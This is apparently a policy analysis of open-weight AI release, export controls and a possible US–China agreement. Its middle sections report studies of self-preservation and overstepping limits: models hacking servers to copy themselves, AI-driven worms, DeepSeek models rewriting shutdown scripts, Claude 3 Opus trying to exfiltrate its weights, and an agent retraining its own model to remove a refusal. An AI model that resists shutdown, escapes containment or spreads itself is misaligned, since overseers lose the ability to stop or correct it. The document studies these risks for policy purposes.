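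The proposal for terrorists and small "pariah states" is nonproliferation, modelled on controls over nuclear and chemical materials. Governments would track high-end chips and stop smugglers, partly with chips that report their location. Developers would protect the weights of the most advanced models from theft. AI companies would build safeguards that detect and block malicious requests, much as suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders. Publishing a model's weights defeats the last two measures.

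Toner agrees that some people would attempt catastrophic attacks and that a single success could kill thousands or even millions. She objects that the strategy tries indefinitely to keep people from reaching a fixed level of AI capability. She compares this to controlling a nuclear bomb that needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to suspect anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on AI would likewise become more invasive and less effective. Export controls cannot stop someone from stacking eight chips in a basement, though they could limit who builds a cluster of hundreds of thousands.

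The objection is convincing against a permanent ban on access but much weaker against a temporary one. Toner herself favours delaying the spread of dangerous abilities so that societies can prepare. She finds that many supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, worry at least as much about takeover as about terrorism and expect the restrictions to last only a short time. Part of the dispute is about how long the controls should last.

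Her argument also applies to an agreement among developer states to withhold such models, because the number of states able to train their own would keep growing. Release is the faster route to misuse, but withholding the models would only delay misuse.

### Does an attacker need only a fixed level?

The premise that misuse needs only a fixed level of capability leaves out the defenders. If a bank's defenders always have a better model than its attackers, the attackers' model may become less dangerous even though its weights never change. Policy would then need to control the gap between the two models, which depends on the frontier. Toner accepts this in part. A stronger model could repair the flaws that a weaker one would exploit, or help develop a vaccine against a virus that a weaker one helped design. She counts such defensive uses as one of several ways to prepare, but doubts that they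 make the frontier the right target for preventing misuse.

Better models help defenders most where a remedy spreads quickly. A software company can send a patch to its customers within a day, whereas a vaccine needs trials, factories and clinics. But even software patches are often installed late, and a defender's better model doesn't help on a machine that nobody updates. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) notes that the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017 used a flaw for which a patch had existed for months. NotPetya alone did more than $10 billion of damage. In the paper's experiment, an AI agent read published warnings about three flaws that had become public only after its model's training ended, and exploited all three.

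The premise therefore holds better for biological weapons than for hacking, where an old model may lose much of its value to attackers if defenders act in time. DeepSeek's release policy of 3 December 2026 allows for both possibilities by using a comparison that moves with the frontier and a fixed capability threshold. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company will compare each new model with the strongest open and closed models in four areas of risk, including loss of control. A model weaker than the best open one in an area can be released under standard procedures. If a model matches the leading closed ones, DeepSeek needs evidence that it remains safely below the critical threshold.

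### Can a released model copy itself?

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes three degrees of loss of control. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but falls short of a national emergency. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be. The premise that the danger comes from the newest systems is most plausible for strict loss of control. A weaker system might still cause bounded loss of control if it could copy itself from one computer to another, because switching off one machine would not stop it.

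In 2025, AISI tested seven frontier models on the separate skills this would take. Given ten attempts at each task, the best model scored above 50 percent in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, but no model had all the skills. A year later, models were completing the whole process in simple settings.

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, told models to break into a web server and install a working copy of an AI model there. Each model had to find a flaw in a website, use it to obtain login details, copy the files (about 119 GB for the largest open model) and start the copy. An attempt succeeded if the copy answered questions. The open models copied themselves, while the closed models copied an open one because they had no access to their own weights.

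| Model | Access | Released | Successful attempts, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| GPT-5 | Closed | August 2025 | 0 of 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Open | 2026 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 2026 | 16 of 48 (33%) |

The smaller Qwen model ran on a single chip that costs one or two dollars an hour to rent. In a further test, after a single instruction, it copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India, using a different flaw each time. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes.

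The targets were easy because each server had one simple flaw, kept its login details where an intruder could find them, and lacked the defences of a real company. The models also had their target's address. Air and colleagues think that finding reachable, badly protected servers with suitable chips is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. Still, the results are evidence against a neat division between misuse and loss of control. Copying is a fixed-level ability, and in this test an open model small enough to run on one chip did better than the best closed models of a year earlier.

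A model that can copy itself won't necessarily try. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) comes closer to testing whether models are inclined to. It had 21 models keep a service running as demand changed, and let them start extra copies of themselves to do it. Two small models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, never made copies. A Llama model with 405 billion weights made them in 80 percent of runs and aimed for more than three in 40 percent. This shows poor management of a system the model was meant to run, which is far from escape. Air and colleagues cite AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in which self-replication scores rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025 with no spontaneous attempts. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* mentions research that treats a model's objectives, persistence and access to tools as far more important than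 its ability to copy itself.

### Worms that people release

A model's inclinations matter less if a person launches it. Guan and colleagues built a computer worm, a program that spreads by copying itself, around an open-weight model that runs on a single graphics chip. When the worm took over a machine with a suitable chip, it installed the model there. Copies on weaker devices sent their queries to machines running the model. The researchers planted common flaws in an isolated network of 33 computers and other devices, then ran the worm 15 times for seven days each. On average, it took control of 23.1 machines per run and copied itself to 20.4 of them.

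They made no attempt to hide the worm, so defenders would have found it easier to notice, but a criminal could make a version that is harder to detect. Stopping such a worm would also differ from stopping an older one, which exploits a fixed list of flaws and runs out of victims when people repair them.

A worm of this kind changes which states an agreement has to reach. The hypothesis is based on the number of states where somebody could run a dangerous model (R), which is limited by the need for chips. But a worm runs on its victims' chips, so someone could launch it from a country with only one suitable machine, and the damage would depend on how well other countries protect their machines.

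In time, cheaper devices might be enough for a model to replicate itself. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study for Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested open models on hardware such as Android TV boxes. The open-weight GLM-5.2 copied a model to all eight machines of a simulated network in four of five trials. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach the same level by the end of 2026 if progress continues at its past rate.

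The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) sets out the objections. The simulated devices had an open connection that required no password, and GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because it was too big for them. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the software project Rocky Linux, wrote that the experiments showed neither hacking nor self-replication. The criticism is fair for now, and Zhou and Freeman call their own forecast a rough estimate. Speed is also a problem, since a model with 26 billion weights, spread over 15 TV boxes, produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a 1,000-token answer would take about 43 minutes.

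The strongest models are also harder to spread because they are larger. Kimi K3's weights take up about 12 times as much space as those of the largest model that Air and colleagues copied. The models that can spread most easily are thus among the weakest. This makes bounded loss of control through released weights a realistic concern, while strict loss of control remains mostly a risk from systems that need a large data centre, as in the four-part argument.

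### Resistance to shutdown

A copy that spreads is harder to stop if it also interferes with attempts to turn it off. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) tested an August 2026 version of DeepSeek's open-weight model for this and other dangers. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment, but Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek had no power to change the findings. The model rewrote the script meant to shut it down in 40 percent of the relevant cases without a provider's safeguards and in 12 percent with them.

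Only the higher figure applies to a downloaded copy, unless whoever runs it adds safeguards. The figure does not show that the model has a drive to survive. Concordia AI often saw signs that the model recognised the shutdown test as a test, and advises caution in reading the result. It also found that the model had limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods. If a model only edits a script, the machine's owner can still cut the power.

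A second Chinese group, Fangcun AI, found similar behaviour in a smaller DeepSeek model in October 2026. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions but could still disable software intended to shut it down. It did so in 39 percent of tests when it had only been warned that it would be stopped (Blanco, 2026, *DeepSeek desactiva su propio apagado en 39% de tests*). When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to between 2 and 3 percent. Much of the resistance may therefore come from the model continuing its task because nobody has told it to stop. This is reassuring only for careful users, because careless or hostile users write the instructions for their own copies and can leave that one out.

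### New aims and faster research

People who hold the weights can also change what a model tries to do. Someone could train a model to spread and resist shutdown, release it, and then be unable to call it back. Misuse would then have led to loss of control by the release route.

Models can also change in ways no one planned. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) describes experiments in which one open-weight model powered both a coding agent and an application that translated plain requests into an invented query language. The application got every test query wrong, and the researchers asked the agent to fix it without mentioning training. The agent fine-tuned the shared model and installed the new version for both the application and future copies of itself. Another such update removed a refusal the model had previously learned. The researchers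 had supplied the weights, the training tools and the means to install a new model, and agents were less likely to choose training if an ordinary software repair was available. Fine-tuning on this scale would almost certainly fall below all the proposed training thresholds.

Released models could also help outsiders with AI research, so publication in one state could open the training route in many others. This may be the most serious challenge to separating the routes. MIRI expects a non-party with few chips to need many years of research to make up for the shortage, but a capable open model could do some of that work. After about four years of progress at the rate assumed above, sixteen unmonitored chips could easily handle a training run that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP. If help from open models doubled that rate, it would take only about two years.

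Nobody has measured how much open models speed up such research. Concordia AI's finding about self-improvement suggests that DeepSeek V4 Pro would not greatly speed it up by itself. But frontier companies already use AI systems in their own research, as AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* notes, and open models match closed ones within months.

### Accidents inside the agreement

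A dangerous system could also come from a laboratory covered by the agreement, most likely in the United States or China. AISI is concerned that models that misbehave while assisting with safety research could make later models less safe in ways that are hard to detect.

In one early warning that Air and colleagues cite, Claude 3 Opus, a closed model, tried to copy its weights out of a simulated company in 35 to 80 percent of trials after researchers trained it on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, the rate was 0.5 percent. In another case they cite, Anthropic's Mythos Preview found real flaws and got out of the closed environment meant to contain it. Despite such cases, OpenAI and Anthropic have both stopped using autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards.

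Adding members would do little to reduce this danger. Suppose, for illustration, that party states have five frontier laboratories, each with a 1 percent chance per year of losing control of a system, and that one weaker laboratory outside the agreement has a 0.2 percent chance. The chance of at least one accident in a year is 5.1 percent. Bringing in the outsider and eliminating its risk would lower this to 4.9 percent. Halving the risk at each of the five laboratories would lower it to 2.7 percent, even if the outsider never joined. If the outsider were reckless and had a 5 percent chance, bringing it in would matter much more. MIRI fears this situation if only cautious states slow down.

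A halt to frontier training, such as the one MIRI proposes, would address accidents in member states by requiring more of those states. A ban on publishing weights would not address them, because companies could keep training and using the same models without releasing them.

The table below sorts the risks by route. Self-copying agents have their own row because they fit neither half of the original argument.

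| Risk | Main route | States that matter | Obligation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a biological weapon | Release at first, training as well once costs have fallen | Developer states before publication; afterwards every state where people can run the model | Withhold weights that have this ability; control laboratory materials |
| Hacking of systems that defenders could repair | Release | Developer states, and states that are slow to repair their systems | Delay publication, and make repairs in the meantime |
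| A self-copying agent that people can contain only at great cost | Release | Developer states, and all states with many poorly protected machines | Test for copying and shutdown resistance before publication; secure networks |
| Faster AI research outside the agreement | Release, which then opens the training route | Developer states, and non-parties with enough chips to use the results | Withhold models that greatly speed up AI research; lower training limits as methods improve |
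| Permanent loss of control of a system trained by a non-party | Training | States that make AI chips or own many of them | Limit large training runs and the supply of chips |
| Permanent loss of control of a system in a party's own laboratory | Neither, since the danger starts inside the agreement | Developer states that have already joined | Halt the most dangerous training, or supervise it and the internal use of its products |

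## Could a few developer states solve the problem by restricting release?

A narrow agreement could bind only the developer states, those whose companies or institutes can train models near the frontier. Each would stop its developers from publishing the weights of any model above an agreed level of danger. The developers could still train such models and sell access to them online. Other states would have no duties, even if people there had many chips for running downloaded models.

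This would close the outsiders' fastest route to new abilities, but one developer in one state can publish weights for the whole world.

### The least restrictive state sets the level

Let a be the highest capability that a state's developers can reach, and r the highest that the state lets them publish. Developers cannot publish what they cannot make, so the most a state can contribute is the smaller of the two numbers. Openly available capability, O, can rise as high as the largest contribution from any state:

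**O = the maximum, over all states, of min(a, r)**

Suppose American developers can build models that score 100 on some scale of hacking ability, Chinese developers 90 and developers in a third state 60. If the United States and China agree not to publish models above 50 and the third state has no limit, O can reach 60. Lowering the joint limit to 30 would gain nothing, because the third state's developers could still publish at 60. If the third state also accepted the limit of 50, O could reach only 50. The least restrictive capable state therefore limits what the other states' restraint can achieve, and the members have little reason to negotiate a limit far below what outsiders can publish.

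The formula gives an upper bound, since developers often publish less than the law allows. The leading American companies, for example, keep their strongest models closed though no rule requires it. An agreement can stop O from rising but cannot lower it, because published weights stay public.

Import bans do not affect O. Cheung and Wang report that by July 2026, discussion in Washington had turned to banning open-weight models by country of origin. Such a ban would keep Chinese models out of American companies' products, but Chinese developers could still publish them for everyone else.

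### Which states could publish a strong model?

China and the United States are the two clear developer states in late 2026. The Chinese companies Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and MiniMax publish weights. American publishers include Amazon, OpenAI and Google. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, adds the start-up Reflection AI and Meta, which planned to publish Muse Spark 1.2.

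Developers in France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates also publish weights, but how far they trail the frontier is less well documented. The South Korean company SK Telecom trained A.X K2, a model about as large as DeepSeek-R1, though size alone is weak evidence of how capable a model is.

The United States could achieve little by restricting release on its own, because the best open model at the start of December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was Chinese. If China alone had restricted release, the lag would have been about three months longer, according to Raschka's figures.

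If both countries stopped, Kimi K3.1 Pro would remain the best open model until a developer elsewhere published something better. How long that would take depends on how far the best developer elsewhere is behind the frontier. The table assumes that developers everywhere improve at the same pace and that both countries stopped in December 2026.

| Lag of the best developer outside the US and China | Time before it matches Kimi K3.1 Pro | Date |
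|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 9 months | September 2027 |
| 18 months | 15 months | March 2028 |
| 24 months | 21 months | September 2028 |

After that date, open models would trail the frontier by the number of months in the first column. An agreement between the two countries would therefore delay the public arrival of a new ability by roughly 9 to 21 months compared with today. The last row corresponds to the couple of years that Scher and colleagues guessed for the next closest developer. The range is rough because nobody has measured the gap properly.

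The delay could be shorter if people kept improving the weights already public. A company in a third country could train Kimi K3.1 Pro further, much as Z.ai turned the base of GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3. But developers in third countries have learned from American and Chinese releases, and would progress more slowly without new ones.

### China's draft export catalogue

Beijing began to consider limits in the summer of 2026. In July the Ministry of Commerce called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai) to discuss restricting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) by CNAS, a Washington think tank. Officials also raised the idea of treating the theft or leakage of AI technology as a national security offence.

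Chinese legal scholars had already suggested ways to divide models into tiers. At a roundtable that China's Supreme People's Court held in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Developers of ordinary open-source technology would only have to file a notice with the regulator. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and come under export controls. Technology central to national security would, in principle, stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish, including any whose weights could help someone synthesise the components of a biological or chemical weapon. Huang's list is closest to what an agreement against misuse would need, because it is based on what a model can do.

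On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology followed with a milder measure. They proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence (商务部, 2026). Twenty-three of them concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The controls do not cover technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers.

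The journalist 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, gives three thresholds for large models, any one of which would make a model restricted:

- at least 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute
- at least 2 trillion weights
- capability among the top ten in the world

The first threshold is a hundred times as high as the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took about a seventeenth of the compute needed to reach the first threshold, so the other two thresholds would probably apply to Chinese models sooner. 荣 lists Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's closed ERNIE 5.0 as having more than 2 trillion weights. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion weights but ranks in the top ten.

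Under a separate test based on training data, companies could not export a model of any size trained on what China classifies as "core data", and would need a licence to export one trained on "important data".

How a restricted model is treated depends on how the company supplies it abroad. The next table follows the ministry's explanation, which Xinhua journalists 谢 and 黄 (2026) reported in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*.

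| How the model reaches foreign users | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Online, through an app, a website or a programming interface | Outside the controls |
| As a lightweight version on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| As weights published in the past | Outside the controls |
| As weights published in future | Automatic licence, in most cases as soon as the company reports the release |
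| Installed in the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence may apply |
| Installed locally abroad in other cases | Ordinary licence |

These rules are odd if the aim is to prevent misuse. A Chinese company would need an ordinary licence to install a restricted model in a foreign bank's data centre, but would get a licence automatically if it published the same weights for everyone, including the bank. The draft makes more sense as a way to keep ownership of valuable technology in China. 荣 connects the draft with Manus, an AI agent developed in China whose company moved to Singapore and agreed to a sale to Meta for more than $2 billion. Chinese regulators blocked the sale in April 2026.

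Even so, the government could use the catalogue to restrict release. The catalogue requires a licence for publication, and the government could make that licence harder to get without writing a new law. A company could also struggle to avoid this requirement by moving abroad, since the interim rules cover a transfer of control to a foreign owner.

The draft already contains one outright ban that might matter more, on technology for using AI to generate malicious code. The ministry says it is worried that non-state groups could obtain this technology. It is unclear whether the ban would cover a general-purpose model such as GLM-5.3, which can build attacks but also do much else. If it did, no automatic licence would be available.

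The ministry took comments until 15 November. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies and name the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value. A commentary account of the state broadcaster CCTV said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing within a week. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, reported the post but could not confirm it. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, so the interim system did not prevent a release close to the frontier.

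In 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a ministry spokesperson also promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. That is reasonable for protecting a commercial lead but not for preventing misuse, where the concern is whether a model reaches a fixed level of ability.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026 deals with release more directly than the catalogue does. The company will approve online service and publication of weights separately, so a model offered in its app will not automatically be downloadable. It gives each model a separate tier for hacking, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, so an average model can still face strict review if it is unusually capable in one of these areas. ChinaTechNews describes the conditions for each tier.

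| Tier | Position in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | Analysis against red lines, measures to reduce the risk, tests without the online service's filters, and approval by an ethics committee; DeepSeek also considers releasing in stages |
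| L3 | Level with or above the leading closed models | Proof of a documented safety margin below the red lines, and the committee's approval |

The tests without filters improve on judging the model as customers see it online. DeepSeek also prefers safety measures that still work after release, according to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026).

The weak point is that L1 sets its boundary at the strongest open model in existence, whoever published it, which is O in the formula above. When any developer publishes a more dangerous model, the boundary rises for DeepSeek as well.

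GLM-5.3 shows how this could happen. Suppose DeepSeek's policy had been in force in July 2026, before Z.ai published GLM-5.3, and DeepSeek had built a model slightly worse at hacking than GLM-5.3. The model would have been ahead of every open model then available, so DeepSeek would have had to analyse it against the red lines and get the committee's approval. Once Z.ai published GLM-5.3, the same model would have dropped to L1. The conditions for L1 do not include the red-line analysis, so DeepSeek could have published the model under standard procedures even if GLM-5.3 itself had crossed a red line.

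DeepSeek can reply that a model weaker than one already in circulation adds little danger, because an attacker would choose the stronger one. This is often true, but it is less convincing if the new model is much smaller, since more people could then run it, or if the stronger model's refusals are hard to remove. Attackers also have alternatives when websites take down one of several similar models.

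The policy permits developers to release L2 and L3 models, and each release raises the level at which others may publish with little review. That level would stay the same if every developer adopted the policy and nobody ever released an L2 or L3 model. DeepSeek's assessors must record both a model's own contribution to risk and the cumulative contribution, which 程 lists among five elements of the estimate. This may slow the rise if they take it seriously. An agreement could stop the rise by comparing new models with the strongest open model on a fixed date, or by applying the red lines to every tier.

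Outsiders will struggle to judge how strict DeepSeek's policy is in practice, because it relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and the company does not commit to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin. The committee has at least seven members, all from DeepSeek's own departments, who can invite outside experts when they see a need. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 刘 (2026) doubts that companies will always keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interest. DeepSeek does separate the staff who evaluate safety from those who manage releases, which helps a little.

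### The American gap

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which would have required a licence to export the weights of advanced closed models anywhere in the world but exempted published weights. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect. Cheung and Wang wrote in August 2026 that the United States still had no legal tool for controlling weights.

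The exemption followed from how export law works. A regulator can forbid a company to send something to a particular buyer or country, but American law treats uploading weights to a public website as publication. *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), by the CCTV account 玉渊谭天, contrasts the American rule, which set conditions by destination, with China's. Because people in any country can download a published file, control by destination could not have worked for open weights, and a release limit has to depend on what the model can do.

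Both governments therefore designed controls on private transfers and left publication almost unrestricted. A developer under either rule could have avoided most of the controls by publishing its model.

An American executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary system for testing high-risk frontier models before release. Little about the system is public, but MacCarthy says it apparently leaves out open-weight models and attributes the omission to a campaign by Nvidia and a new association of smaller technology companies. The campaigners opposed proposals to restrict Chinese models, and MacCarthy thinks they won more than they needed.

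As a result, similar models get very different treatment. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because of a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta then planned to publish the weights of the model's successor. On MacCarthy's reading, that release would not get the government review that applies to closed models. CAISI does test open models such as Kimi K3, but it has no power to stop a release.

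### The case for an American-Chinese understanding

Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper argue in The Wire China that open weights are a good place for the American and Chinese governments to start. Both promote open models as a source of growth, and both would suffer if a disaster turned the public against them. American media reported that the misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups was one of three AI topics planned for the summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in Beijing, though neither government confirmed this. When China's commerce ministry announced the draft catalogue, it also offered to work with other countries on the risks of AI spreading and escaping control.

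Loke and Casper propose starting with a technical working group to compare concerns and good practice. The group could later write common standards for high-risk open models and perhaps agree on red lines. MacCarthy also favours a narrow technical agenda and points out that the two countries already cooperate against online scam centres and networks that share child abuse images. Officials were due to begin talks on AI safety in September 2026.

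China would give up more than the United States under a joint limit, because Chinese companies publish the strongest open models. Chinese policymakers also value open weights as a way to soften the effect of American chip controls, and might suspect that Washington wanted to remove that advantage in the name of safety. Loke and Casper acknowledge this danger. An agreement would therefore probably need to include something that China wants.

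MacCarthy instead proposes that the United States require any model sold in its market to comply with its safety rules, and use that requirement as leverage in the talks. This might have some effect, since Zhipu, for one, published its weights partly to win American customers. But it could also confirm the Chinese suspicion.

Guaranteed hosting might be a better offer. A Chinese developer could give its weights under contract to a few foreign cloud companies, which would run the model for local customers with filters and logs. The developer would keep its foreign business, customers' data would not have to go to China, and the weights would stay off public websites. However, China's draft catalogue makes this kind of arrangement harder to license than publication. The two governments would have to make it easier instead, and trust the cloud companies to protect the weights from theft.

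A modest first agreement could cover only a few abilities, such as giving a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon. Neither country gains commercially from publishing those abilities, and developers could publish everything else. The agreement would do less about hacking, because the abilities that help attackers also help the people who repair software.

### Checking compliance

Publishing a model's weights is easy to detect because anyone can notice a new file on Hugging Face, download it and test it, whereas an inspector looking for a forbidden training run may have to find a hundred chips in a container. Loke and Casper give this ease of detection as a main reason for optimism, because neither side would need to trust the other or admit inspectors.

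Their argument works well for some rules. If the parties agreed that every open model must come with test results and have safeguards that can't easily be removed, researchers anywhere could check each release, and the developer could fix any failures in the next one. The argument works less well for a ban on publishing dangerous models, because by the time the other side detects a violation, people all over the world have copies. The agreement could therefore fail on the first breach even if detection were perfect.

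The agreement must then rely mostly on the threat of punishment, which has limits. A government might claim that the weights were stolen, and the other side could find that hard to disprove. The developer might also have released a dangerous model by honest mistake. CNAS warns that regulators lack reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities, so some models that should fail their tests will pass.

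Checks before publication would reduce both problems. Moonshot AI put Kimi K3 online 11 days before it published the weights, which left time for the British and American tests, and Z.ai allowed two weeks for GLM-5.3. An agreement could require a delay of, say, two months between putting a model online and publishing its weights. DeepSeek's separate approval for weights would fit such a rule easily.

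The testers would need more than ordinary online access. To run a hostile fine-tuning test like OpenAI's on gpt-oss, they would have to work with the weights, either at the developer's site or through a service that lets them fine-tune the model under supervision. A rival government's experts would learn a lot about the model this way, so the developer might prefer testers from a neutral country, or an exchange in which each government's own institute runs agreed tests and shares the results.

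Limits on size would be simpler to verify, since anyone with the file can count the weights. But they would have treated GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 alike, although the later model was far better at building attacks. Training compute is a poor guide for a similar reason, and nobody can determine it from a published file. The parties could use size to decide which models to test, then use the test results to decide which may be released.

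### The reward for staying open

When some states restrict release, publishing becomes more attractive to the rest. If American and Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, a developer elsewhere could win as much attention with a much weaker model as DeepSeek did with R1, because it would have no strong open-weight competitors. It would attract customers who want to keep their data on their own machines. Its government might enjoy the prestige, while most of any harm would fall on other countries.

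This temptation would be small at first. Kimi K3.1 Pro and other existing models would still be free, and a newcomer would gain little until it could beat them, which might take 9 to 21 months on the estimates above. After that, its advantage over those models would grow with each month that the large states held back. The members would do best to approach likely publishers early, before those companies had a business to defend.

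The two governments' most useful offer may be chips, because they could make large sales conditional on the buyer's state accepting the release limit. They could also offer cheap access to hosted models. China's draft catalogue already includes easier exports for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries joined as founders in July 2026. Accepting a release limit could become a condition of such benefits.

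These offers would work less well on a state that wanted a dangerous model to circulate, for example to weaken its enemies. But that state would first have to train the model or obtain it from someone else, and few states hostile to both the United States and China have enough chips to train one. A dangerous release is more likely to happen because a careless government sees no danger in its leading AI company's latest model.

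### More states that could publish

If models become dangerous at a fixed level of ability, the number of states able to build them will grow. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could now repeat the training of Kimi K2.5 in under six months. If the computation needed keeps falling threefold a year, the same cluster would need only about six days three years from now. A state that could not produce a particular dangerous model when the agreement began might therefore be able to produce it easily a few years later.

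The risk of a dangerous release grows with the number of capable states outside the agreement. Suppose each of these states has a 10 percent chance per year of letting a developer publish a dangerous model, independently of the others. With three such states, the chance that at least one does so within a year is 27 percent. With ten it is 65 percent, and with twenty it is 88 percent. The 10 percent figure is only an illustration, but because a single release is enough, even fairly careful states together pose a large risk.

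The parties could plan for this by setting a threshold at which a state must join. They might invite any state whose companies had published a model within two years of the frontier, or that had enough chips to train one. Such a state would take on the same duty to test and withhold models, while other states would still have none. This resembles the separate obligations in Gilligan's model and would keep the agreement small in its early years. A fixed danger level would eventually bring in dozens of states, including many whose governments have never had to supervise an AI developer.

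## Why do governments promote open weights, and does that rule out limits?

Many of the governments that would have to accept a release limit now encourage companies to publish weights, or rely on weights published elsewhere. Their reasons differ, and they would want different things in return for a limit.

### China

China has far fewer AI chips than the United States. According to Cheung and Wang, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 percent of American computing power. Bogaart and colleagues give shares that imply closer to 14 percent, which would still be a large handicap. Cheung and Wang also report that America's four biggest technology firms spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while their Chinese rivals spent under $40 billion. When a Chinese company publishes a model, developers around the world can improve it on their own machines,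 without using China's chips.

Publishing weights also helps Chinese chipmakers. Liang said it takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's, and most AI developers write their programs for Nvidia's software. A chipmaker that has a popular model's weights can adapt its products to that model directly.

Chinese officials also see open weights as a form of security. A bank or an army that holds the weights can run the model offline on secret data. The legal scholars Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei point out that a closed Chinese model would keep the data in China, but its owner could still cut off the service.

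Influence abroad is another motive. Zhang argues that countries which adopt Chinese models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and rules that come with them. President Xi Jinping put it more gently at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, urging countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" (Xi, 2026, *Full text*, the official English version of the speech). He also promised developing countries 5,000 places on training programmes over five years, AI centres run with six regional groups, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries.

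The day before, 29 states had signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) lists Russia, Brazil and Serbia among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian states. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (Fudan University, 2026). RCC, a grouping of post-Soviet communications authorities, reports that WAICO's functions include aligning technical standards and supporting an open-source ecosystem.

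Cheung and Wang compare WAICO to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, through which China offered poorer countries development finance. In their view, WAICO mainly offers access to models. But anyone can download published weights, so China cannot reserve them for members. Any advantage of membership has to come from things China can withhold from non-members, such as training, hosting and easier exports.

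### The United States

The Trump administration made its case for open models in July 2025. Its *2025 AI Action Plan* argues that start-ups can use them without depending on a closed provider, that many businesses and governments have data too sensitive to send to one, and that academic researchers often need the weights for rigorous experiments. The administration also wanted leading open models "founded on American values", because open models could become global standards. NTIA had earlier suggested that openly available weights could strengthen cooperation with allies and build new relationships with developing countries.

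China's success with open models has made that aim more urgent. Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, reports that developers have published more than 150,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, compared with 83,000 derived from Google's models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the US government to make safer open models a national priority so that China does not dominate the field. Safer American models would protect ordinary users who switched to them, but would do little to stop attackers, who can choose whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards.

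Industry has pressed the government not to rush into restricting open models. More than 200 companies and other organisations, including Nvidia, Google, Meta and OpenAI but not Anthropic, signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated 24 July. The signatories argue that open weights increase competition, lower costs and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They ask for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, shared datasets and testing tools, and no "premature restrictions".

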